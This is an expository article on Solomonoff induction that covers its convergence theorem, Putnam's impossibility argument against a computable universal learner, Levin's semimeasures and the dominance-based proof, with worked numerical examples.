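# Solomonoff induction as a universal predictor: what its convergence theorem guarantees and what it implies about superintelligent agents

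## Predicting a sequence by averaging over programs

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s. The method treats every computer program that can make forecasts as a candidate rule and gives each a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As data arrive, weight shifts towards the programs that forecast them well, and the prediction at each step is the weighted average of all the forecasts. No computer can complete the calculation, so the method serves as a theoretical standard.

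Solomonoff induction's reputation rests largely on one theorem. Solomonoff's average may predict a sequence less well than a rival forecasting rule, but if a program can implement the rival, the total amount by which the average does worse over the whole future stays below a fixed number, roughly the length of that program in bits.

Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose the innate wiring of an infant's brain amounts to a 75-megabyte program for predicting what the eyes will see next. Then Solomonoff's average will accumulate at most 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, more prediction error than the infant, however long they both watch. A video feed of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 60 frames a second delivers about 4 billion bits every second, so the limit on the total extra error is smaller than the first second of data.

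Because the total deficit is fixed, the average deficit per symbol shrinks as the sequence grows. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) accordingly states that the expected extra loss per observation tends to zero. The total deficit need not be zero. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the simplest example, a sequence of all zeros. A machine that can only predict zeros forecasts it perfectly, while Solomonoff's average always incurs some loss because it assigns some probability to other continuations.

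The usual lesson about learning, however, is that no method is universal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates the reason, which is that every learning algorithm carries restrictive assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. The "no free lunch" theorems give one version of this lesson. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes them as saying that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible data sets.

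Both results can hold at once. If every binary sequence is equally likely, no rule, including Solomonoff's average, can beat giving each bit even odds. The theorem guarantees only that the average will not do much worse than any computable rule, and on patternless data no computable rule does better than guessing. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and reject the equal-likelihood assumption as absurd for the actual world. Sterkenburg is more cautious. Reading the theorem as a guarantee of finding the data's true source requires assuming that the source is computable, which is hard to evaluate. The restriction to computability is easier to defend if the theorem is read as comparing prediction methods, since the methods people can build are plausibly computable.

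### One bit at a time

The sequences consist of 0s and 1s. At each step, the forecaster has seen a string of bits and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. It then sees that bit and predicts the one after. Bits are enough in principle, because symbols from any larger alphabet can be encoded in bits. For example, one frame of the video feed above is a string of about 66 million bits, which a forecaster can predict one at a time.

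Predicting tomorrow's weather is already a sequence prediction problem, and Rathmanner and Hutter show how to recast other problems as one. For classification, the sequence lists each item followed by its label (x₁c₁x₂c₂ and so on) and ends with a new item, whose label the learner predicts. For regression (estimating a function from examples), the function's values replace the labels. The learner never writes the function down, but appending a new point to the sequence gives a prediction of the function's value there. Sterkenburg calls the set-up very general, though it is universal only to the extent that other learning problems can be recast in this way.

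*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) uses films to illustrate a drawback of the recoding. A rule that separates black-and-white films from colour ones should be easy to learn, but the coded sequence contains the films as well as the labels, and any realistic account of how films come about is enormously complex. The standard error bound covers the whole sequence, so it is small only if the films and the labelling rule are jointly simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov can prove only a weaker guarantee for the labels alone.

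### Predictors and measures

A predictor is a rule that assigns, for every finite string of bits, a probability to each possible next bit. For example, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2) to the next bit being 1 after *a* ones and *b* zeros. This probability is 1/2 before any data and 1/4 after two zeros.

Multiplying a predictor's successive forecasts gives a probability for a whole string. Laplace's rule gives 000 the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and it gives 001 the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The two add up to 1/3, which is its probability for 00. In general, a probability measure over infinite binary sequences is a function μ that gives the empty string probability 1 and satisfies

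μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

for every string x. The measure for a fair coin gives each string of length *n* the probability 2⁻ⁿ. A rigid pattern such as 0101... is also a measure, one with all its probability on a single sequence.

Conversely, a measure μ determines a predictor, which gives a 1 after x the probability μ(x1)/μ(x). Measures and predictors are therefore nearly interchangeable (the ratio is undefined only when μ(x) = 0). For example, Laplace's rule can be treated as a forecasting method or as a hypothesis about a world in which each new bit is more likely to resemble the bits before it.

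### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with two working rules. In state A, print 0, move right and switch to state B; in state B, print 1, move right and switch to state A. On a blank tape this machine writes 0101... forever. The definition puts no limit on time or memory, so Turing machines can compute some functions that would need more storage than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

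Something is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it. A number with infinitely many digits is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired precision. Similarly, a measure is computable if a program can take any string and tolerance and return the string's probability to within that tolerance. For example, the measure for flips of a coin is computable if the probability of heads is π/4, but not if that probability has digits that no program can list.

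Some Turing machines, called universal, can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it as input, much as a laptop runs the software on its disk. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) follows the standard practice of fixing one universal machine as the reference machine. This machine serves as the programming language in which program lengths are counted, and choosing a different one changes those lengths by at most a constant.

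The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program on the reference machine that produces it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is all 9s, so a one-line loop can print it. The other is random, so its shortest program has to contain the digits themselves, which takes over 3,300 bits.

A measure also has a complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and this can differ greatly from the complexity of the data. For example, a sequence of a thousand coin flips almost certainly has no short description, even though the rule "give each bit probability 1/2" has a very short one. The theorem's bound depends on the complexity of the rival's rule, so complicated data do not by themselves make the bound large.

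### Scoring forecasts

Log loss penalizes a forecast by minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and only about 0.014 bits for 0.99. It is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, a forecaster's total loss on a string depends only on the probability its measure gives the whole string. Laplace's rule gives 000 probability 1/4 and so loses 2 bits on it, while the fair coin gives it 1/8 and loses 3. A predictor's regret relative to another is its total loss minus the other's, so the coin's regret relative to Laplace's rule is 1 bit. A predictor's regret can later fall if it predicts the following symbols better than the other does.

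### A mixture of three hypotheses

A Bayesian mixture combines a list of measures into one. Each measure μᵢ gets a positive prior weight wᵢ, fixed before any data arrive, and the weights sum to at most 1. The mixture's probability for a string is the weighted average

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + ...

The predictor forecasts each bit by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts using their current weights. When the bit arrives, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

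For example, the list might contain three programs: "always 0" with weight 1/2, "alternate 0101..." with weight 1/4, and "fair coin" with weight 1/4. The data in this example are 0101....

The first bit is 0, which has probability 1 under "always 0", 1 under "alternate" and 1/2 under the coin. The mixture therefore gives it probability 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, and updating changes the weights to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The second bit is 1, which has probability 0 under "always 0", 1 under "alternate" and 1/2 under the coin. The mixture gave it a probability of only 2/7 + 1/14, about 0.357, so it had favoured 0. The update permanently reduces the weight of "always 0" to zero.

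| Bit | Weight of "always 0" | Weight of "alternate" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability of the actual bit | Loss in bits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 1.485 | 1.678 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.152 | 1.830 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.944 | 0.082 | 1.913 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.971 | 0.043 | 1.956 |

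The mixture never again gives the wrong bit the higher probability. Its total loss is 1.9986 bits after ten symbols and approaches 2 without reaching it. This limit comes from the prior weight of "alternate", which is 1/4. That hypothesis gives the true sequence probability 1 at every length, so the mixture always gives the sequence probability at least 1/4, and its total loss cannot exceed −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The convergence proof uses the general form of this lower bound on the mixture's probability, called dominance. "Alternate" has zero loss on these data, so the mixture's regret relative to it is also below 2 bits.

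The ceiling on total loss depends on the data. If the sequence is 0000..., the total loss approaches 1 bit, because "always 0" started with weight 1/2. If the bits come from real coin flips, they soon rule out both patterns. From then on, the mixture makes the same forecasts as the coin hypothesis, and its total loss stays exactly 2 bits higher. These calculations hold even if no hypothesis on the list is true.

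The same arithmetic is relevant to language models, which are trained to minimise log loss on the next token. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that a sufficiently flexible model makes the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture over many sources if its training on sequences from those sources reaches the minimum loss.

The three-hypothesis mixture cannot learn a pattern missing from its list. If the sequence is 00110011..., the first three bits rule out both listed patterns and leave only the coin. The mixture then loses one full bit on every later symbol, although a simple program predicts the sequence perfectly. Adding that program to the list would fix this case, but countless other patterns would still be missing.

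The drastic remedy is to list every program, but the weights must then have a finite sum. If every string of length *n* counted as a program with weight 2⁻ⁿ, the 2ⁿ strings of each length would contribute a total of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The usual convention is to allow only codes in which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum at or below 1. A rule with a program of *k* bits then has weight 2⁻ᵏ, and the mixture's total log loss exceeds the rule's by at most *k* bits.

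Evidence can quickly overturn even very lopsided weights. Arbital compares a 1-bit program that always gives a 1 the probability 0.99 with a 200-bit program for Laplace's rule, on data that are half ones. Relative to the longer program, the short one gains about one bit with each 1 and loses more than five with each 0, so it loses its initial 199-bit advantage in fewer than a hundred symbols.

But a list of every program includes some that run forever without producing a forecast, and no general test can identify them in advance. What does it mean to average over such a list, and could any computer calculate the predictions?

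## 1963–1964: Putnam's argument against a universal learner and Solomonoff's proposal

No computer could calculate the predictions of a mixture over all programs. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff's main paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument that shows why. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had been trying since the 1940s to turn inductive reasoning into a branch of logic.

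### Carnap's inductive logic

In deductive logic, premises either entail a conclusion or they don't. Carnap wanted to measure how strongly premises support a conclusion they don't entail. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he described one kind of probability as a logical relation between two sentences, which he called the degree of confirmation. On this view, the evidence might confirm a prediction to degree 0.9, and anyone could work out that number from the two sentences alone.

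According to Solomonoff's *Notes on Scientific Method*, Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols and postulated a function P that gives every string a probability. The degree to which a string x confirms that the next symbol will be 1 is then P(x1)/P(x), the same ratio that turns any measure into a predictor.

The hard part is choosing P. If every string of a given length gets the same probability, the forecast stays at 1/2 regardless of the earlier symbols. Carnap rejected this choice because it makes learning from experience impossible. The function he favoured gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule when there are two kinds of symbol.

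Carnap also held that prediction does not require scientific laws, since P gives forecasts directly from past data. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, quotes him granting in 1966 that no machine could invent new theories. Carnap still believed that a machine could often calculate how strongly the evidence supports a given prediction.

### Two conditions that conflict

Putnam's "Degree of Confirmation and Inductive Logic" placed two conditions on any such method, and Sterkenburg restates both in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018). The detection condition is that if the data follow any computable pattern, the method must, from some point on, always give the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. The computability condition is that a program must be able to carry out the method. Putnam's own version of the computability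 condition was weaker, and required only that a program could work out how many more confirming symbols would push the probability above 1/2.

Putnam's example was a sequence with one colour at the prime-numbered positions. He argued that scientists could discover this pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning must be able to detect it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Carnap himself would consider only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. He added that his published methods did not assume that the data were ordered.

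Putnam's proof starts from any computable method and builds a sequence to defeat it. At each step, Putnam calculates the probability the method gives to a 1. If it is above 1/2, he makes the next bit 0; otherwise he makes it 1. He then adds that bit to the method's input and repeats. The first six steps against Laplace's rule are as follows.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Loss in bits | Total loss |
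|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.585 | 2.585 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 | 3.585 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.322 | 4.907 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 | 5.907 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.222 | 7.129 |

The result is 101010..., a very simple pattern that satisfies even Carnap's restriction, because each symbol depends only on the one before. Laplace's rule counts symbols and ignores their order, so its predictions never reflect the alternation. After 100 symbols it has lost about 103 bits, slightly more than the 100 bits lost by giving each symbol probability 1/2, while a short program predicts the sequence perfectly.

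Adding the alternating pattern to the method would not help for long, because the construction can start again from the improved method. The earlier mixture of "always 0", "alternate 0101..." and "fair coin" gives a first 1 a probability of only 1/8, so the construction chooses 1. That eliminates both patterns and leaves only the coin, whose forecast is always 1/2, and the construction chooses 1 at every later step. The mixture loses three bits on the first symbol of 1111... and one bit on each symbol after that.

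The constructed sequence is always computable, because a program only slightly longer than the method's own can run the method and print each bit the construction specifies. The method never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the detection condition, and its total loss after *n* symbols is at least *n* bits.

If a program can only approximate the forecasts, it cannot always determine whether a probability is exactly 1/2. Approximating to within 0.1 is enough, because the chosen bit then has a probability below 0.6 and the method still loses at least 0.73 bits on every prediction.

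The same reasoning shows that no program can compute the mixture over all programs. On a sequence that a *k*-bit program predicts perfectly, the mixture loses at most *k* bits in total. If the mixture were computable, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which its total loss grew without bound. But some program of finite length predicts that sequence perfectly, so the mixture's loss on it could not exceed the program's length in bits.

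Putnam thought the trouble was peculiar to Carnap's approach. He complained that if Carnap were right, science "could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". He argued that scientists use theories to predict. In his account, they accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far, and will eventually settle on the true one if somebody proposes it.

But this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable patterns without also including programs that stop producing output, so the supply is either incomplete or uncomputable. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked in 1994 why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help. Sterkenburg argues that a Bayesian mixture is in the same position, since it too will converge on a true hypothesis if that hypothesis is on the list. This part of Putnam's case against Carnap therefore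 fails, but the impossibility proof turns out to apply to every method of prediction, not just Carnap's.

### Solomonoff's models

Solomonoff had studied in Chicago while Carnap was there. Independently of Putnam, he set out to build roughly what Putnam had declared impossible. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) posed the problem as extending a long sequence of symbols, and he used Carnap's notation for the degree of confirmation that a given symbol comes next. He wanted a system "at least as good as any other that may be proposed".

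The paper offers four models. One is the weighted mixture over computable measures, and Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff himself noted that it is not computable. Another obtains probabilities from the inputs to a universal Turing machine. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives a later and cleaner statement of this idea:

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of S) over all programs S whose output begins with x

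To avoid double counting, the sum includes a program only if deleting its last bit would stop the output from beginning with x. P(x) is the chance that the machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of coin flips, because the chance that the flips begin with a particular *k*-bit program is 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs produce output beginning with 0101, and that their lengths are 3, 5 and 5 bits. Then P(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. If the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print 0 next, and the other 5-bit program prints 1, the probability that the next bit is 0 is (5/32)/(6/32), or 5/6. If the next bit is in fact 1, only the program that printed 1 remains, and it determines all later forecasts.

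The programs are deterministic, but the method can still handle random data. A short instruction, *c* bits long, can tell the machine to copy the rest of the input to the output. Adding any *n*-bit string after it gives a program of *c* + *n* bits that prints that string. P therefore gives every string at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that a fair coin would give it. In effect, the coin is one of the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2⁻ᶜ.

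The greater weight of short programs corresponds to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The scheme also fits a maxim attributed to Epicurus, which is to keep every theory consistent with the observations. Li and Vitanyi made this second connection in 1992.

Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor explains the guarantee. The guarantee comes from dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. In the three-hypothesis mixture, exchanging the weights of "always 0" and "fair coin" would change the size of the bounds, but there would still be bounds. Weights with a finite sum must eventually shrink along an infinite list, so some hypotheses must have small weights, but the theorem does not require these to be the ones people would call complicated.

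Solomonoff presented few rigorous results in 1964, and he thought it likely, but not certain, that his first model was equivalent to the other three. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the framework precise in the early 1970s, and Solomonoff published the convergence theorem in 1978.

### What he kept and what he gave up

Solomonoff's predictor meets Putnam's detection condition, which is easy to show for a sequence that follows a definite rule. If a 200-bit program prints the sequence, the predictor's total log loss never exceeds 200 bits. Each time the predictor gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss grows by at least one bit, so this can happen at most 200 times. After the last such failure, the probability stays above 1/2, as Putnam required. Similarly, a probability of 0.99 or less adds at least 0.0145 bits, so it can occur fewer than 13,800 times. The same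 argument works for any threshold below 1, so the probability given to the actual bit converges to 1.

Solomonoff's proposal gives up computability, but he did not regard this as a serious defect. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications* (2009), he wrote that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". In the 2003 paper, he advised finding as many high-weight terms of the sum as time allows, even though nobody can know whether a particular term is the largest.

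### Reliable or optimal

A "universal" predictor could mean either of two things, and Sterkenburg separates them.

A predictor is universally reliable if, for every computable measure μ, its forecasts converge to μ's probabilities with probability 1 when μ generates the data.

A predictor is universally optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor, whatever the source of the data. With log loss, this means that its total loss exceeds that of each computable predictor by at most a constant, which may depend on the computable predictor but not on the sequence or its length.

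Reliability and optimality differ when the source is not computable. Consider a coin whose probability of heads has digits that no program can list. Reliability gives no guarantee for this coin, but an optimal predictor can lose only a constant more than Laplace's rule, which is computable and whose forecasts approach the observed frequency of heads. Unless the coin is extremely lopsided, the expected loss of Laplace's rule over a million tosses is only about nine bits more than that of someone who knew the exact probability, so an optimal predictor also does well.

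As Sterkenburg notes, optimality does not guarantee that the universal predictor converges on every sequence where some computable predictor does. The bound applies to total loss, so occasional bad forecasts can recur forever if better forecasts in between make up for them.

The optimality reading resembles a defence of induction by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but argued that it will succeed if any method can. He made this argument about long-run frequencies, using the "straight rule", which predicts that the frequency observed so far will continue. If the frequency has a limit, the rule's predictions will converge to it. Otherwise there is no limit for any method to find.

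Sterkenburg reports that this defence was ultimately unconvincing, and some of its gaps are easy to see. It applies equally to any rule that adds a correction to the observed frequency, as long as the correction eventually fades to zero, and such a rule could give absurd forecasts for the first billion observations. And on 101010..., the straight rule correctly settles on a frequency of 1/2 but misses the alternating pattern. Solomonoff's version is stronger on both counts. It is compared with every computable predictor, and its bound holds at every length, although the constant in the bound may be larger than any amount of data that people will ever collect.

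### Whether the proposal answers Putnam

Reichenbach's argument requires that somebody could use the winning method. If the only usable methods are the computable ones, the mixture over them is at least as good as any of them, up to a constant, but Putnam's proof implies that the mixture is not computable, so nobody could use it.

One reply to Putnam is to widen the class of methods, as Levin's framework does, to include probability functions that a program can approximate from below, with guesses that rise towards the true value and never fall. This larger class contains its own universal mixture, which therefore seems to be both optimal and eligible. Sterkenburg objects that no program can approximate the mixture's forecasts from below. A forecast is a ratio, P(x1)/P(x), and it falls when the approximation to the denominator rises, so the approximate forecasts can move down as well as up.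 He concludes that Putnam's argument stands, since relaxing the standard further does not help and a version of Putnam's construction works at every level.

A defender could instead drop optimality and claim only reliability. Sterkenburg replies in his 2026 chapter that if computability no longer matters, the plain mixture over computable measures is already reliable and is easier to interpret than Levin's version. He also responds to the suggestion that Solomonoff's proposal is the best compromise between Putnam's conditions, saying one could equally conclude that it fails both.

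Advocates such as Vitányi are more impressed. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, he credits Solomonoff with partially resolving the old problem of where Bayesian priors should come from, since one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, though he notes that this distribution is incomputable. Putnam's proof does not refute Vitányi's claim, which concerns an ideal standard, but it does rule out any algorithm that meets that standard.

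Solomonoff's advice to approximate runs into the same obstacle. To announce a probability, a forecaster must stop calculating at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable, and Putnam's construction supplies a simple enough sequence on which they never succeed. If no program could make that decision, the forecaster is relying on something uncomputable. A truncated version may still predict well on the data people care about, but the evidence for that has to come from studying the truncated version.

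## 1970–1978: Levin's semimeasure and the proof of convergence

No program can list all the computable measures, because such a list would make their mixture computable, which Putnam's argument has already ruled out. Given the list, a second program could give the *i*-th measure the weight 2⁻ⁱ and calculate the mixture to any accuracy, since the terms after the twentieth, for example, add less than a millionth in total.

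A program can list all programs by printing every string of bits in order of length. Removing the ones that run forever instead of defining a measure is hard, because no general test can identify them.

Sterkenburg compares this with an older fact about functions on the whole numbers. No program can list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, ... that return an answer for every number, because g(*n*) = fₙ(*n*) + 1 would then be another such function that differs from every function on the list. The argument fails if the list may include programs that sometimes fail to answer. If g is the seventh program, it must calculate g(7) before it can add one to get g(7), so it runs forever. Leaving g(7) undefined creates no contradiction, and a program can list all the functions in this larger class.

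Levin did the same for probabilities. He enlarged the class of hypotheses to include programs that may stop producing output, and a program can list this larger class. He published the idea in *The complexity of finite objects* (1970), a survey with Alexander Zvonkin, and developed it in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*.

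### Monotone machines and semimeasures

The programs run on a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) describe in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* as a Turing machine with three tapes. It reads input from one tape and writes output to another, moving in only one direction on each, and uses the third for its working. It cannot erase output, so reading more input can only extend what it has already printed.

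If the input bits are coin flips, each monotone machine T assigns every string x the probability that T's output begins with x.

| Input begins with | Chance | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0101... forever |
| 10 | 1/4 | a copy of the remaining input |
| 11 | 1/4 | 01, and then nothing more |

The chance that the output begins with 01 is 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/4 = 13/16. The chance that it begins with 010 is 1/2 + 1/32 = 17/32, and for 011 it is 1/32. These last two chances add up to only 9/16. The missing 1/4 comes from inputs that begin with 11, for which the machine prints 01 and then runs forever without printing a third bit.

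A semimeasure is a function ν that allows for such losses. It satisfies

ν(empty string) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

for every string x, where a measure would need equality in both. A semimeasure still yields forecasts by division, but they may sum to less than 1. After 01, the small machine's forecast is 17/26 (about 0.65) for a 0 and 1/26 (about 0.04) for a 1, which leaves about 0.31 unassigned.

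Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for obtaining a class that a program can list. The unassigned probability could also be read as the probability that the data, or even the universe, ends at that point. He finds this reading unconvincing because the reason for studying binary sequences was that they can encode any prediction problem, so they could encode the end of the data too.

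Solomonoff preferred to remove the gap by rescaling the two forecasts to sum to 1 while keeping their ratio. This normalisation turns the forecasts above into 17/18 and 1/18.

### Approximation from below

A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a series of values that rise towards the true value and never exceed it. All the probabilities defined by a monotone machine have this property. We can approximate the probability of 010 by running the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adding the probability of each new shortest input that yields output beginning with 010. The total never falls, but nobody can be sure at any point how much more it will grow.

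Wood and colleagues rely on the standard converse result that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine with coin-flip input, except possibly for its value on the empty string. The computable measures correspond to the machines that, with probability 1, keep printing forever.

Levin had to relax two requirements at once, exact sums and full computability. Hutter (2003) explains in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that relaxing computability alone would add no new measures. The probabilities that a measure gives to the strings of a given length sum to exactly 1, so if lower bounds on them sum to 0.99, each bound is within 0.01 of the true value. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable, and the class becomes larger only if the sums may fall short of 1.

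Levin's dissertation also contains the method that produces the list. His general theorem concerns integer-valued functions such as complexity, but the idea is easy to describe for semimeasures. The method treats every program as a source of claims such as "the probability of 01 is at least 0.3". It accepts a new claim only if some semimeasure could satisfy it together with all the claims already accepted from that program. Checking this takes a finite calculation, because only finitely many claims have arrived. If a claim fails the check, the method accepts nothing more from that program.

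A program whose claims are consistent passes every check, so the list includes all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, many of them more than once. A program that fails a check still defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure, made up of the claims accepted before the first failure, so the list contains nothing else.

The trick does not work for measures. If the probabilities a program has assigned to strings of length two add up to 0.9 so far, the program may be slowly defining a measure, or it may never assign the remaining 0.1. No finite amount of checking can distinguish these cases.

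### Two definitions of M

The universal mixture M now has two definitions. The first is Solomonoff's coin-flip formula from 1964, applied to a universal monotone machine U, which can imitate every other monotone machine:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x

The restriction to minimal programs, those that need their last bit to print x, avoids double counting as before.

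The second definition is a Bayesian mixture over the semimeasures on Levin's list, with positive, lower semicomputable weights that sum to at most 1. The usual choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that identifies ν on the list. Levin proved that no other weights meeting these conditions can exceed 2^(−K(ν)) by more than a constant factor, which is the same for every ν.

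Mathematicians had long known that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved a closer relationship, that both define exactly the same set of functions if one ignores the empty string. (On the empty string, M is always 1 and a mixture is always less than 1, because the list includes semimeasures that start below 1.)

Every M is a mixture because each of U's programs starts with a code word that specifies which machine to imitate, followed by the input for that machine. If the code word for machine Tᵢ has *k* bits, coin flips produce it with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and U then behaves exactly like Tᵢ. M is therefore the sum, over all the machines, of Tᵢ's probabilities weighted by 2⁻ᵏ.

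For the other direction, Wood and colleagues build a machine from a mixture. They split each weight into powers of two and assign a code word to each part. For example, a weight of 3/8 splits into 1/4 and 1/8, so that hypothesis gets a two-bit code word and a three-bit one. A standard theorem guarantees that suitable code words exist as long as the weights sum to at most 1.

The result concerns the sets of functions, so the M of a particular machine need not equal the mixture with weights 2^(−K). Two versions of M stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, but Sterkenburg notes that this is far from guaranteeing that they make the same predictions.

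He adds that the coin flips need not be fair. A universal machine fed flips of a computable biased coin can define the same functions, and a program's probability then depends on its mix of heads and tails as well as its length. This supports his doubt that a preference for short programs explains the method's success, because the same M can also be described without giving shortness such a direct role.

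### Dominance

With the second definition, dominance follows in one line. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. Every computable measure μ is on Levin's list, and therefore

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.

With the first definition, the exponent is the length of the code word for a machine that produces μ. This length may differ from K(μ) by a constant *c* that depends on U but not on μ or x, so the right-hand side becomes 2^(−K(μ)−c) μ(x).

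For example, the small machine above has a two-bit code word, 10, for copying its input, so it gives every string at least a quarter of the probability a fair coin would. It gives 011 exactly a quarter, 1/32 compared with 1/8, so the inequality can be tight.

M belongs to the class that it dominates, since the sum over the list is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Hutter confirms that no computable semimeasure dominates all the computable measures. He also shows that the larger class of all measures that a program can approximate, whether or not from below, has no member that dominates the rest.

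Other functions can have the dominance property without being an M. Any program that prints x can be modified to stop once it has printed as many bits as x contains. The added instructions must specify that number, which takes few bits. So M always loses a certain fraction of its probability at x. Wood and colleagues take a dominating semimeasure and change its first step so that it loses nothing there. The result still dominates everything on the list, but it cannot be an M. The convergence proof still applies to it, because the proof uses only dominance and the semimeasure inequalities.

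### The proof

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem covered the normalised version of M, and Péter Gács later extended it to the unnormalised one. In the theorem, a computable measure μ generates the data, and the forecaster, who does not know μ, predicts with M. The proof below uses the weights 2^(−K(ν)). For the random-input definition, K(μ) becomes K(μ) + *c* throughout.

Start with the total log loss. Rearranging the dominance inequality and taking logarithms gives

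log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ)

for every string x that μ can produce. The left side is M's total loss on x minus the loss of a forecaster who knows μ. Since it never exceeds K(μ), neither does its average. Writing E for the average over strings of length *n*, each weighted by its probability under μ,

E[log₂(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ K(μ).

The chain rule then splits the total into steps, because a string's probability is the product of the forecasts for its bits. At step *t*, let *p* be μ's probability that the next bit is 1, and let q₁ and q₀ be M's forecasts for 1 and 0. The expected extra loss at that step, given the bits so far, is

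dₜ = p log₂(p/q₁) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/q₀).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how much it costs to use one probability distribution when another is correct. Adding up the steps gives

E[d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₙ] ≤ K(μ).

(If M gives the empty string less than 1, the sum is smaller still.)

The next step converts extra loss into distance between probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, in the form needed here, is

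dₜ ≥ (2/ln 2)(p − q₁)².

Suppose for the moment that q₀ = 1 − q₁, and write *q* for q₁. Measure the extra loss in natural logarithms and subtract 2(p − q)². The result is 0 when q = p, and its slope as *q* changes is

(q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4).

Because *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. So the result cannot fall as *q* moves away from *p* in either direction, and it is never below 0. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the extra loss is 0.0294 bits and the lower bound is 0.0289.

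If M loses probability at this step, q₀ is less than 1 − q₁. That makes dₜ larger and leaves the squared difference unchanged, so the inequality still holds. The argument needs the two forecasts to sum to at most 1. Hutter therefore warns against replacing M(x) with 2^(−K(x)), even though the two are roughly equal. The sum 2^(−K(x0)) + 2^(−K(x1)) can exceed 2^(−K(x)), in which case the forecasts would sum to more than 1.

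Combining the last two inequalities gives the theorem:

E[the sum over all steps of (p − q₁)²] ≤ (ln 2/2) K(μ), which is about 0.347 K(μ).

The right side does not depend on *n*, so the bound holds for the entire infinite sequence. The sum of squared differences is therefore finite with probability 1, since its average would otherwise be infinite. Its terms must then shrink to zero, so M's forecasts converge to μ's probabilities with probability 1. This permits exceptions, and some of them turned out to be sequences that count as random for μ.

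Published versions of the bound can differ by a factor of two. Hutter and Solomonoff both give (ln 2/2) K(μ) when they square the difference for only one of the two symbols. Solomonoff's 2003 paper also gives K(μ) ln 2 for the sum of the squared differences over every symbol. With two symbols and normalised forecasts, a forecast that is 0.1 too high for 1 is 0.1 too low for 0, so the second sum is twice the first.

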